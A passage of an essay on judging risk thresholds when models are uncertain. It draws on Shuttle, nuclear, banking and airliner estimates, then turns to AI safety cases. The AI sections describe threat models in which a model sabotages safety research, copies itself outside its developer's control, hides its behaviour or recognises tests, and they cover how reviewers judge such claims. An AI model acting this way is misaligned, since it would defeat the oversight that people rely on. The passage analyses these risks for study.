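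Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviewed the replies to the theorem and found only the objection to the utility function convincing. Some economists had argued that an infinite value for the first extra unit of future consumption doesn't imply an infinite total payment. If a society could guarantee the future some consumption, consumption could no longer fall to zero, and further units would have a finite value. Millner replied that no climate policy can guarantee any future consumption.

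A utility function that stays finite at zero consumption avoids the infinity. But Millner shows that combining different people's preferences can bring it back, even if each person places a finite value on avoiding catastrophe. In some cases the most risk-averse people determine the result, however few they are.

### Requiring the worst model to pass

The assessor in the opening example could calculate a mean because she had given each model a probability. She might instead think all three models are possible but have no good reason to choose 90%, 9% and 1%. *A Satisficing Framework for Environmental Policy Under Model Uncertainty* describes climate policy as a case where no single assignment of prior probabilities captures the uncertainty. One response is to keep a set of probabilities, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. The assessor would then say the risk is between one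 in a million and one in 100.

Many people dislike unknown probabilities in themselves, which economists call ambiguity aversion. For example, they would rather bet on an urn known to contain 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, even if they can choose the colour. Weitzman thought that ambiguity aversion might not be needed as a separate principle for open-ended catastrophes, because ordinary expected utility already gives people a strong reason to fear unknown probabilities.

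*Decision-making under model misspecification* (Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues, 2026) compares several rules for making decisions with uncertain models. Expected utility averages over the models, as the mean does. The maxmin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed, judges each action by the least favourable model in the set. Applied to risk thresholds, it would require that model to meet the limit. The assessor's machine would then fail any limit stricter than one in 100.

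Under this rule, a model's probability doesn't matter once the model is in the set. If the assessor gave the pessimistic model a probability of one in a billion instead of 1%, the mean would fall to about ten in a million, but the worst case would still be one in 100. If she removed that model, the worst case would drop to one in 10,000. The result depends on which models she includes, so she needs a reason for that choice.

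The right model may also be missing from the set altogether. To allow for this, a further rule considers every possible probability distribution, but penalises each one according to its statistical distance from the nearest accepted model. A parameter, λ, represents how much the decision-maker fears that all the accepted models are wrong. In the simplest case, there is one accepted model, which gives a probability *q* to a catastrophe with loss *L*. The rule treats this danger as equivalent to a certain loss of

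(1/λ) ln[1 + *q*(e^(λ*L*) − 1)].

If *q* is one in a million, the equivalent loss is 1.7 millionths of *L* when λ*L* is 1, about 29 millionths when it is 5, and about 2,200 millionths when it is 10. As λ grows without limit, the decision-maker treats the catastrophe as certain.

Ghirri and colleagues applied these rules to climate scenarios and found that fear that the model is wrong leads to smaller carbon budgets and less reliance on temporarily overshooting them. They describe λ as a matter of taste, so evidence about the climate can't determine its value.

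The maxmin rule has no such parameter, but it requires a different kind of evidence than the mean does. To meet a limit of one in 100,000, the assessor would have to rule out both of her more pessimistic models, not just show that they are very unlikely.

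## How have estimates of rare disasters turned out?

The weight a pessimistic model deserves depends partly on how often reassuring estimates have been wrong. Spaceflight, nuclear power and banking have all produced very low estimates of risk that people could later compare with events.

### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report, he found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

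Feynman started from the record of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 4%. He thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature rockets. Great care might bring the figure slightly below 1 in 100, he thought, but 1 in 1,000 was probably unachievable. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that with people on board the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

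The managers also misread their own record by counting flights with damaged booster seals as successes. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several earlier flights, in one case to a depth of a third of the seal's radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut three times as deep, so the managers said they had a safety factor of three. But any erosion was a failure, because the seals were not supposed to erode at all, and nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight.

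NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and retired the fleet in 2011 after 135 flights, a loss rate of about 1 in 68. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million if the managers' figure had been right, and 39% if the engineers' had been.

As the Shuttle programme was ending, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk at earlier dates. It put the risk for the first flight at 1 in 12. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compared the recalculated risks with predictions analysts had made during the programme.

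| Date of estimate | Basis | Chance of loss per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | Similar approach, with more use of data | 1 in 35 |
| 1986 | NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1986 | Working engineers | About 1 in 100 |
| 1995 | Partial risk model | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Partial risk model | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full risk model, after both losses | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

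Even the engineers seem to have been too optimistic about the early flights. According to collectSPACE, NASA later used a model to estimate the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. At those rates, NASA could have expected to lose two or three Shuttles in its first 25 flights, and it lost one. The chance of losing at most one was about 25%, so the estimates are believable, but the flights alone can't confirm them.

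Engineers knew about the dangers that caused both accidents but underestimated them. They knew that the seals could fail in the cold, which destroyed Challenger, and that foam from the fuel tank could hit the orbiter, which destroyed Columbia. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that the risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed analysis would have shown at the time.

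Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over those first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes, and that it fell substantially only after the disasters. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, more debris hit the orbiter and the estimated risk rose by about 80%.

### Nuclear reactors

In the early 1970s, American water-cooled power reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, that shows only that the yearly risk per reactor was below about 1.5%. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) therefore built its estimate from parts. A team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, listed events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, and traced what would happen if each safety system then worked or failed. For each system, the team worked backwards to the pump failures, valve failures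 and human errors that could disable it, and combined their rates.

After three years, the team put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year and suggested their probabilities might be off by a factor of five either way. They admitted they couldn't prove they had considered every possible accident, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would change the overall risk much.

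Multiplying failure rates together can give a very small probability, but the result is only valid if the failures are independent. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) uses the Fukushima plant in Japan to show how this can go wrong. The plant had 13 backup diesel generators. If each independently had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, 12 of them would fail together about once in 100 billion years. In 2011 a tsunami disabled 12 of them at once.

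The regulator later asked a panel to review Rasmussen's work. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. The study had handled failures with a common cause poorly, which would make the figure too low, but it had also ignored operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which would make it too high. The panel was certain only that the study had understated its margin of error, and could not say by how much.

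In a footnote that bears directly on premise 1, one member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the risk of a core melt was well below the limit already set by experience. The industry contractor Science Applications, Inc. disagreed. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's figure was most likely 12 times too high, although it too found the error range far too narrow.

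The regulator accepted the panel's findings. Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident helped restore the study's reputation because Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important causes of meltdowns, and both played a part in this one, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

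The accident record since then has been worse than the study's central estimate, but how much worse depends on who is counting:

| Source | What it counted | Core melts per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and colleagues | Three accidents, with Fukushima as one | 1 in 5,000 |
| Raju | Six accidents, with Fukushima as one | 1 in 2,541 |
| Raju | Eight damaged reactors | 1 in 1,906 |

Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one in 3,704 reactor-years. The worldwide rate has therefore been four to ten times the Rasmussen study's estimate, around or just beyond the edge of its error range. But the study covered only American water-cooled reactors, which had one core melt in roughly their first 4,000 reactor-years. If the true rate were one in 20,000, the chance of at least one melt in that period would be 18%, so this record doesn't refute the study's estimate. It is harder to reconcile with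 the contractor's view, which would make the chance less than 2%.

Benjamin and colleagues classify only Fukushima as an accident caused by a danger that the study had properly included. At Three Mile Island, poor instruments misled the operators, a problem the study had left out, and no analysis at the time covered the kind of errors made at Chernobyl. Counting only Fukushima gives one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the study's figure. Three accidents are too few to prove much, but this result is consistent with such analyses doing reasonably well on the dangers they include.

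Raju makes the much stronger claim that the accident record rules out, with near certainty, the industry's estimates for newer designs. Developers and operators of these designs have put the chance of core damage at between one in ten million and seven in ten million per reactor-year. If the lowest of these figures had applied to the world's reactors up to 2012, the expected number of accidents would have been 0.0015. There were at least six.

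These estimates are hard to check against past accidents because they are for new reactors and the accidents happened in old ones. Raju allows for improvement, but the main calculation assumes that reactors have become at most 50 times safer since the first commercial plants. The industry's figures imply that new reactors are hundreds or thousands of times safer than the historical average, so this assumption nearly rules those figures out from the start. Rose and Sweeting give some indirect support to Raju's scepticism, since they found little or no sign that the industry had learned from accidents, depending on which list of accidents they used. But the two best-known new designs, the French EPR and the American AP1000, have run for fewer than 100 reactor-years between them, and the absence of an accident in that time shows only that their yearly risk is below a few per cent.

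### The markets in August 2007

In August 2007 several hedge funds run by Goldman Sachs lost a great deal of money within days. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, told the *Financial Times* that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (2008), Kevin Dowd and colleagues calculated that if daily price changes followed a normal distribution, a loss that large would happen about once in 10¹³⁵ years, compared with the universe's age of about 10¹⁰ years.

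Goldman Sachs's losses suggest that the normal model was wrong, not that the bank was unlucky. Under a distribution with the same standard deviation but fatter tails (Student's t with four degrees of freedom), a 25-standard-deviation loss would happen about once in 2,000 years of trading. Several in a row would still be too unlikely if each day's loss were independent, but bad days in financial markets come in clusters. Even someone who had been 99.9999% sure of the normal model should have abandoned it after the first of these losses.

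This was a loose remark to a journalist, and the bank had never published a safety case containing that number. Even so, the episode clearly shows a risk that came almost entirely from the chance that the argument behind the estimate was wrong.

### Airliners

Commercial aviation is the best evidence that very low estimates can be right. *Big Bang, Low Bar* gives rough figures of 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or about one accident per 10 million flights.

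In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist John Downer accepts that airliners are extremely reliable, but denies that the tests and calculations done before certification could have established this. In his view, an estimate of a new airliner's reliability rests largely on the service record of its predecessors. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, so each new airliner closely resembles earlier ones that have flown for tens of millions of hours. Investigators study every crash, and engineers correct the problems they find.

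On paper, regulators assess reactors much as they assess aircraft, but Downer thinks the reactor figures deserve much less trust, because reactors are few, their designs vary more, and accidents are too rare for engineers to learn much from them. Airlines make about 36 million flights a year, so a change in an accident rate of one in 10 million flights would show up within a few years. The world has only about 400 reactors, so confirming that each one's annual accident risk is below one in a million would take thousands of years.

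If Downer is right, estimates for aircraft should fail where the design is new, and some have. Raju mentions the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787, which were new to large airliners. Boeing estimated that they would give off smoke once in 10 million flight-hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000, nearly 400 times the predicted rate. Nobody died, and regulators grounded the fleet until Boeing had changed the battery system. The 737 MAX had new flight-control software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

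The good record of airliners therefore offers little comfort about a new kind of catastrophe.

### Forecasters

When there is no record or model to rely on, people often ask experts for their judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out whether discussion would make such judgements converge. Ezra Karger and colleagues described it in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The 169 participants were 80 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biology, and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events months or a few years ahead.

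Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others from their own group, then joined mixed teams, and finally read other teams' arguments. The organisers paid for accuracy on questions that would soon be settled and for persuasive explanations. Because the remaining questions could not all be settled before 2100, they also rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say.

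The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. Four months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Each group had heard the other's best arguments and had money at stake, so ignorance or carelessness does not easily explain the disagreement.

The obvious way to choose between the groups is to compare their accuracy so far. In 2025 the institute scored the questions that had been settled and found no significant difference overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had put the chance of an AI system winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts had put it at 8.6%. Two systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

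The extinction forecasts will never be scored properly. Nobody would be left to score them after an extinction, and humanity's survival would be only weak evidence about which group was right. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving to 2100, and the experts gave it 94%. If humanity does survive, someone who now thinks each group equally likely to be right should then favour the superforecasters by only 51 to 49.

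Forecasts of AI progress can be scored much sooner. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, reviewed 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, and only the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had passed that by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had himself expected AI models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94% by September.

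One surprise, that AI improved faster than expected, could explain nearly all of these errors, so they count for less than the same number of mistakes about unrelated subjects. They concern the speed of progress and are not direct evidence about danger, but someone whose low estimate of the danger relied on slow progress now has a reason to revise it. A good record of forecasting elections and wars is weak evidence of good judgement about a technology that is changing this quickly.

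### Counting only the disasters

Challenger, Fukushima and the Castle Bravo bomb test are famous because they went wrong, so a list of famous cases will make safety estimates look worse than they are. Suppose engineers build 1,000 machines and estimate that each has a one-in-100,000 chance of disaster over its lifetime. They are right about 990 of them, but the other ten actually have a one-in-ten chance each. On average, those ten will cause one disaster and the 990 will cause about 0.01. About 99% of disasters would then involve a mistaken estimate, even though 99% of the estimates were correct.

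There is also a bias the other way. If a machine has a stated risk of one in a million and a true risk of one in 1,000, it will almost certainly never have an accident, so nobody will discover that the estimate was a thousand times too low. The flaw in the Brookhaven collider's safety case came to light only because two physicists reread the argument.

Avoiding both biases would require a list of estimates compiled before the outcomes were known. The closest example in spaceflight is Benjamin and colleagues' table of 19 launch systems, successful or not, that first flew between 1957 and 1998. About 28% of the systems' early launches failed, compared with 7% of all their launches. This shows that new systems are much riskier than mature ones, but most of these rockets had no calculated risk to compare with the result.

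From this and other engineering records, Benjamin and colleagues conclude that in new systems, unknown and underestimated dangers commonly add four or five times the risk from the known ones. They suggest adding a margin to the calculated risk, ranging from zero for a system that has been used at least 125 times to nine times the known risk for one developed in an extreme hurry. But most of their data come from rockets that failed fairly often. An estimate of 1 in 50 can be at most 50 times too low, while an estimate of one in a million can be thousands of times too low, an error as large as the Shuttle managers made. A margin that worked for rockets could therefore be far too small for a one-in-a-million estimate.

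Famous failures can still set a minimum for how often very low estimates are badly wrong, even if many successes went unnoticed. The Shuttle managers' figure and Boeing's battery estimate are two such failures. If engineers have made no more than 100,000 estimates of this kind, which is only a guess, then at least one in 50,000 has been badly wrong. If a new estimate has that same chance of being badly wrong, the risk can meet a limit of one in a million only if the chance of catastrophe, given a badly wrong estimate, is below 5%. For a limit of one in a billion, that chance would have to be below one in 20,000.

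A particular safety case may well be better than average. The Shuttle managers had hardly any argument for their figure, while dozens of physicists have examined the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider. But nobody has kept a record of how often arguments of that quality fail.

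## Can a danger without precedent be estimated?

Assessors can consult the records of rockets, reactors and airliners. For a catastrophe that has never happened, they usually start by listing the ways it could happen, and the list may omit the most important one.

### The catch-all hypothesis

In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Astronomers considered an undiscovered planet near the Sun, a belt of dust, and a slightly flattened Sun as explanations. The right explanation was general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915, so a list of hypotheses made in 1859 could have included it only as "something else".

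Philosophers of science call this entry the catch-all hypothesis. A complete list needs one, because the probabilities of all the hypotheses must add up to 100%. Suppose there are two named hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, and a catch-all, C. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence E, gives

P(H₁|E) = P(E|H₁)P(H₁) / [P(E|H₁)P(H₁) + P(E|H₂)P(H₂) + P(E|C)P(C)].

An astronomer in 1859 could work out how a hidden planet would affect Mercury, and so estimate P(E|H₁). But nobody could calculate P(E|C), the probability of Mercury's observed orbit under theories nobody had thought of.

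The missing number can make a large difference to a safety assessment. Suppose engineers are about to test a new kind of machine. They think it has a 90% chance of being safe, a 9% chance of having a flaw they know how to look for, and a 1% chance of having some other dangerous flaw. A safe machine always passes the tests, and one with the known flaw passes only 1% of the time. If the machine passes, the chance that it has some other flaw falls from 1% to about 0.01% if the tests catch 99% of such flaws, but rises to 1.1% if they catch none. The engineers designed the tests around the flaw they knew about, so they can't rule out the higher figure.

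A clean test multiplies the odds of "safe" over "known flaw" by 100, regardless of P(E|C), the probability of a clean test under the catch-all hypothesis of an unknown flaw. But a risk threshold limits the total probability of catastrophe, which includes the risk from unknown flaws.

If the engineers assumed the worst, that a machine with an unknown flaw would always pass, no amount of testing would lower the 1%, which was itself a guess. To meet a limit of one in a million, they would have to show that such a flaw had less than about a one-in-11,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. This is the argument-failure term again, and here the argument fails because the list is incomplete.

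### Estimating the chance of something new

If there are enough past events, Good–Turing estimation can replace that guess with a measurement. It uses the share of observations whose type has appeared exactly once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new type. Alan Turing devised the method while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

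Suppose a factory has a log of 200 incidents, sorted by cause, and 12 of the causes appear only once. The chance that the next incident will have a new cause is about 12/200, or 6%.

To see why, suppose one report is drawn at random from the log and treated as if it had just arrived. Its cause is new to the other 199 reports only if that cause appears once in the whole log, which is true of 12 of the 200 reports. If incidents are independent and each cause keeps the same frequency, the average of this fraction over many such logs exactly equals the average chance of a new cause after 199 incidents. The method doesn't require knowing what the missing causes are, or even how many there are.

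If the log contained no one-off causes, the formula would give zero, but by the rule of three, an unseen cause could still account for up to 1.5% of incidents. Ruling out a cause responsible for one in a million incidents would take about three million reports.

The estimate also depends on how the engineers sort the reports. If they file everything under "equipment failure", there are no one-off causes and the estimate is zero. If they describe each incident in enough detail, every cause is unique and the estimate is 100%. The method estimates how often new causes will appear, but not how dangerous they will be.

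For a catastrophe that has never happened, the formula gives 0/0. After one catastrophe it gives 1/1, which would mean the next is certain to be of a new type. A few more events hardly improve the estimate. The three best-known reactor core melts, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, had different main causes, so the formula gives 3/3. That is a fair warning against preparing only for a repeat of the last accident, but 100% is not a credible estimate.

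Counting near misses would give a longer record to estimate from, but only if near misses have the same causes as catastrophes, in roughly the same proportions. This is doubtful for a technology that changes quickly, because last year's incidents involved different machines.

### AI and the search for a usable limit

Advanced AI is the main current example of a danger without precedent. Some researchers fear that AI systems could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, or help someone cause one. No such catastrophe has happened. New models replace old ones within months, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

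In 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in South Korea to define the point at which severe risks from their AI systems would be intolerable. That year, Koessler and colleagues considered how a company might do so. They thought a limit on risk was the ideal test in theory, because risk is what people care about, but that estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to settle decisions.

They recommended using the limit indirectly. A company would first choose an acceptable level of risk, then model the steps by which an AI system's abilities could lead to harm. It would use this model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and would add safeguards when a system reached that level. The company could then make most decisions by testing abilities. But the ability level would be only as reliable as the risk model, and a danger missing from the model would not affect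 that level.

Koessler and colleagues also saw that a fixed limit could both help and hurt a company's honesty. The company would find it harder to look at an estimate and then decide that this much risk is acceptable, but it would also have a reason to produce a low estimate.

Two years later, the field still lacked agreed methods. Ziosi and colleagues found that most existing standards for managing AI risk were written for systems with narrow uses, and that most organisations did not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Many of these dangers could therefore have been foreseen, but are missing from the lists because organisations did not look for them systematically.

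### Writing the disasters down

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make the lists longer. One team would write detailed stories of catastrophes that have not happened. Insurance underwriters, working separately, would estimate the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers would combine the results. Each round would add some catastrophes that no one had imagined before.

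American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In a 2024 exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The scenario specified the amount of explosive, the wind direction and the neighbourhoods in the path of the fallout. No such attack had taken place, but an insurer could look up which of its customers were in the area.

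To combine the estimates, Carpenter and colleagues start with a standard insurance model in which disasters occur at random and each causes a random loss. The expected yearly loss is the average number of disasters per year times the average loss from each. Suppose, to take invented figures, that past AI accidents have occurred once a decade and cost $2 billion each. Based on the past alone, the expected loss is $200 million a year. If the writers then describe a $500 billion disaster that the underwriters expect once in 1,000 years, it adds $500 million a year, bringing the total to $700 million, more than three times the estimate based on the past alone.

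Carpenter and colleagues think the method could also calm exaggerated fears. A vague story of AI bringing down the economy may sound likely until a detailed version shows how many separate things would have to go wrong. They want the writers and underwriters to stay independent, which should make it harder for a vivid story to receive a high probability just because its author believes it.

The method clearly improves on using only the past, but it can't confirm that a total risk is below a limit, because the total covers only the listed dangers. Carpenter and colleagues accept that it "cannot eliminate deep ambiguity". The underwriters also have no claims record to learn from, so a figure such as "once in 1,000 years" is still a judgement.

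Good–Turing estimation might at least show whether the writers were running out of ideas. If several teams worked separately and produced a total of 200 scenarios, of which 30 appeared only once, the next scenario would have about a 15% chance of being new. But this figure would cover only scenarios that such teams could come up with, so it would not reflect a danger that none of them would ever think of.

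### Linking the causes of harm

Another approach breaks one kind of harm into measurable parts. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the limits that AI companies set for help with cyberattacks. Many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" that assessors could interpret differently. One company, Magic, was more specific. Its limits included a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding new software vulnerabilities. Jackson and colleagues thought that many limits relied too heavily on tests of AI ability or on a few narrow scenarios, and too little on evidence about attacks.

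They propose using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which arrows connect causes to effects and each effect has a table of its probabilities given its causes. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send messages to trick people into revealing passwords or sending money.

A very small network, with invented numbers, shows how this works. Suppose 30% of phishing messages are convincing when criminals write them unaided, and 80% are convincing when they use AI. People fall for 10% of convincing messages and 2% of the others. The success rate without AI is

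(0.3 × 0.1) + (0.7 × 0.02) = 4.4%,

and with AI it is

(0.8 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.02) = 8.4%.

AI therefore nearly doubles the success rate. Critics can point to which number they dispute, and researchers can update the calculation after a new experiment on one step. A company could then set its limit on harm, such as a 50% rise in successful attacks, instead of on a test score.

Phishing suits this method because it is so common that researchers can count how often people are fooled. Even then, the numbers soon go out of date. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI system in early 2025 to attack 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms. By November, investigators had found a state-sponsored group whose AI did 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign.

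For an AI takeover, there would be no success rates to count. The network would also omit any route its designers had not thought of. They could add a box labelled "other causes", but filling in its table would be the same problem as estimating P(E|C).

### A safety case that may not detect danger

AI companies now publish safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One of the most detailed is the *Risk Report* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published in August 2026. Part of it concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report considers eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself outside the company's control.

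Two of its main claims are about the catch-all. One is that severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely, and the other is that the company's "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that dangers outside the eight routes add little risk. Anthropic says it could be wrong because its models might be better at hiding their behaviour than it believes, they might recognise tests more often, and dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow. The company rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

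METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than on Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

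These two judgements may seem to conflict, but a simple calculation shows how both can be right. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that the risk is low before reading the report. If the risk is low, the company's methods have a 95% chance of producing a report that says so. If the risk is high, they still have an 80% chance of producing the same report. After reading it, the reviewer should be

(0.9 × 0.95) / [(0.9 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.8)] ≈ 91%

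sure that the risk is low. The reviewer agrees with the conclusion but has learned almost nothing from the report. If the methods had only a 10% chance of missing a high risk, the reviewer's confidence would rise to about 99%.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

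METR had made a similar split judgement in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the danger of AI automating research (METR, 2026). It did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low, but accepted the conclusion on other evidence. In November, METR assessed the August report's section on the same danger in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So there was still room for disagreement about a limit on ability, which is supposed to be easier to check than a limit on risk.

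An argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous also depends on measuring its abilities reliably. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the two main models in Anthropic's August report, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 did too well for the tasks to measure the upper limit of its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, partly because its results fitted the trend set by earlier models. This is reasonable evidence about one model, but it relies on the trend continuing, and the argument gets weaker with each more capable model.

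"Low" is also hard to compare with a risk threshold. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators very rarely set limits in words alone. Two reviewers could agree that a risk is low when one of them means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in 100,000.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks it is too early to talk of verifying safety claims. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that most companies' claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and good scores may only show that training has taught it to pass the tests. Even a limit on the risk over the next few months is hard to support, because AI might suddenly start improving itself much faster. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of their evidence so that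 other scientists can judge it.

### Calculating the chance that humanity survives

Some people give a number for the whole danger anyway. AI researchers call it P(doom), the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, estimate it by listing the ways in which humanity might survive:

1. Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
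2. Humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
3. AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity.
4. AI becomes extremely powerful and some systems have dangerous goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. To calculate the chance of that, Cappelen and colleagues take the stories in order, estimate how likely each is to fail if the earlier ones have failed, and multiply the four probabilities. Estimating the chances this way allows for connections between the stories. For example, a world that has failed to agree on a ban may also be worse at cooperating on oversight.

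They argue that ruling out a significant risk would require unreasonable confidence in these stories. The table shows how much confidence, assuming for simplicity that it is the same for every story.

| Chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones fail | Probability that humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 66% |
| 40% | 13% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 60% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 97% | Just under 1 in a million |

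To show that the risk is below one in a million, someone would need about 97% confidence in every story, or more in some to make up for less in others. That would include 97% confidence that people could detect and disable every dangerous system in a world where some extremely powerful AI had dangerous goals. Cappelen and colleagues think that no safety system could be made reliable enough to control ever more powerful AI. Their argument works well against anyone who is sure that the danger is negligible but can't explain why.

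Multiplying four probabilities together is much less useful for choosing between 2.6% and 13%. Setting each at 40% gives the first figure and setting each at 60% gives the second, and few people could defend such a judgement to within ten points. The structure of the argument doesn't provide any evidence either. Someone could list four ways to survive an alien invasion: there are no aliens, they can't reach the Earth, they are friendly, or humans could defeat them. Putting each at 50% would also give a 6% chance of destruction. The aliens are less worrying because there are good reasons to give some of those four a much higher probability. The estimate therefore depends on the reasons for each probability.

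Cappelen and colleagues give reasons for doubting each story. Companies are investing heavily in making AI more capable. A ban would have to bind every country, even though each could gain by breaking it. Humans and powerful AI systems may want the same scarce resources, and human attempts to control the systems would be another reason for conflict. These are good reasons, but they don't determine whether a story's chance is 50% or 80%.

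The list also has a catch-all problem. Because it covers ways to survive rather than ways to be destroyed, leaving one out makes the risk look too high instead of too low. For instance, humanity might also survive because powerful AI systems with dangerous goals go undetected but fight mainly among themselves. Cappelen and colleagues call their four stories the main paths to survival, so their method needs a further judgement about how much the other paths matter.

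Their figure is also hard to compare with other people's. They consider a period of a few thousand years, and count a drastic, lasting fall in population or a loss of human autonomy as destruction. The forecasters in the previous section estimated the risk of extinction by 2100. If a 6% risk were spread evenly over 3,000 years, only about 0.15 percentage points of it would fall before 2100. The danger is more likely to be concentrated around the time when extremely powerful systems first appear, but then the calculation depends on that date, which is also uncertain.

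### Are such numbers good enough to act on?

According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method for calculating P(doom). Each estimate reflects one person's views about how fast AI will develop, how hard it will be to control and how well governments will respond. People also define "doom" differently. A government that based a law on such a figure would be relying on a personal judgement that looked like a measurement. Carpenter and colleagues go further, writing that when nobody can list the possible outcomes, probabilistic reasoning "loses much of its meaning".

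*Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that there is no alternative to using rough and disputed probabilities, because somebody has to decide and doing nothing is just one of the options. It compares AI with the Challenger launch. The engineers who warned against launching had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and NASA would have been wrong to ignore them for that reason. A company that releases a model also makes a judgement about its risk, even if it never states a number. If it would not have released the model at a risk of 1%, it has acted as though the risk were lower, and writing the figure down lets other people challenge it.

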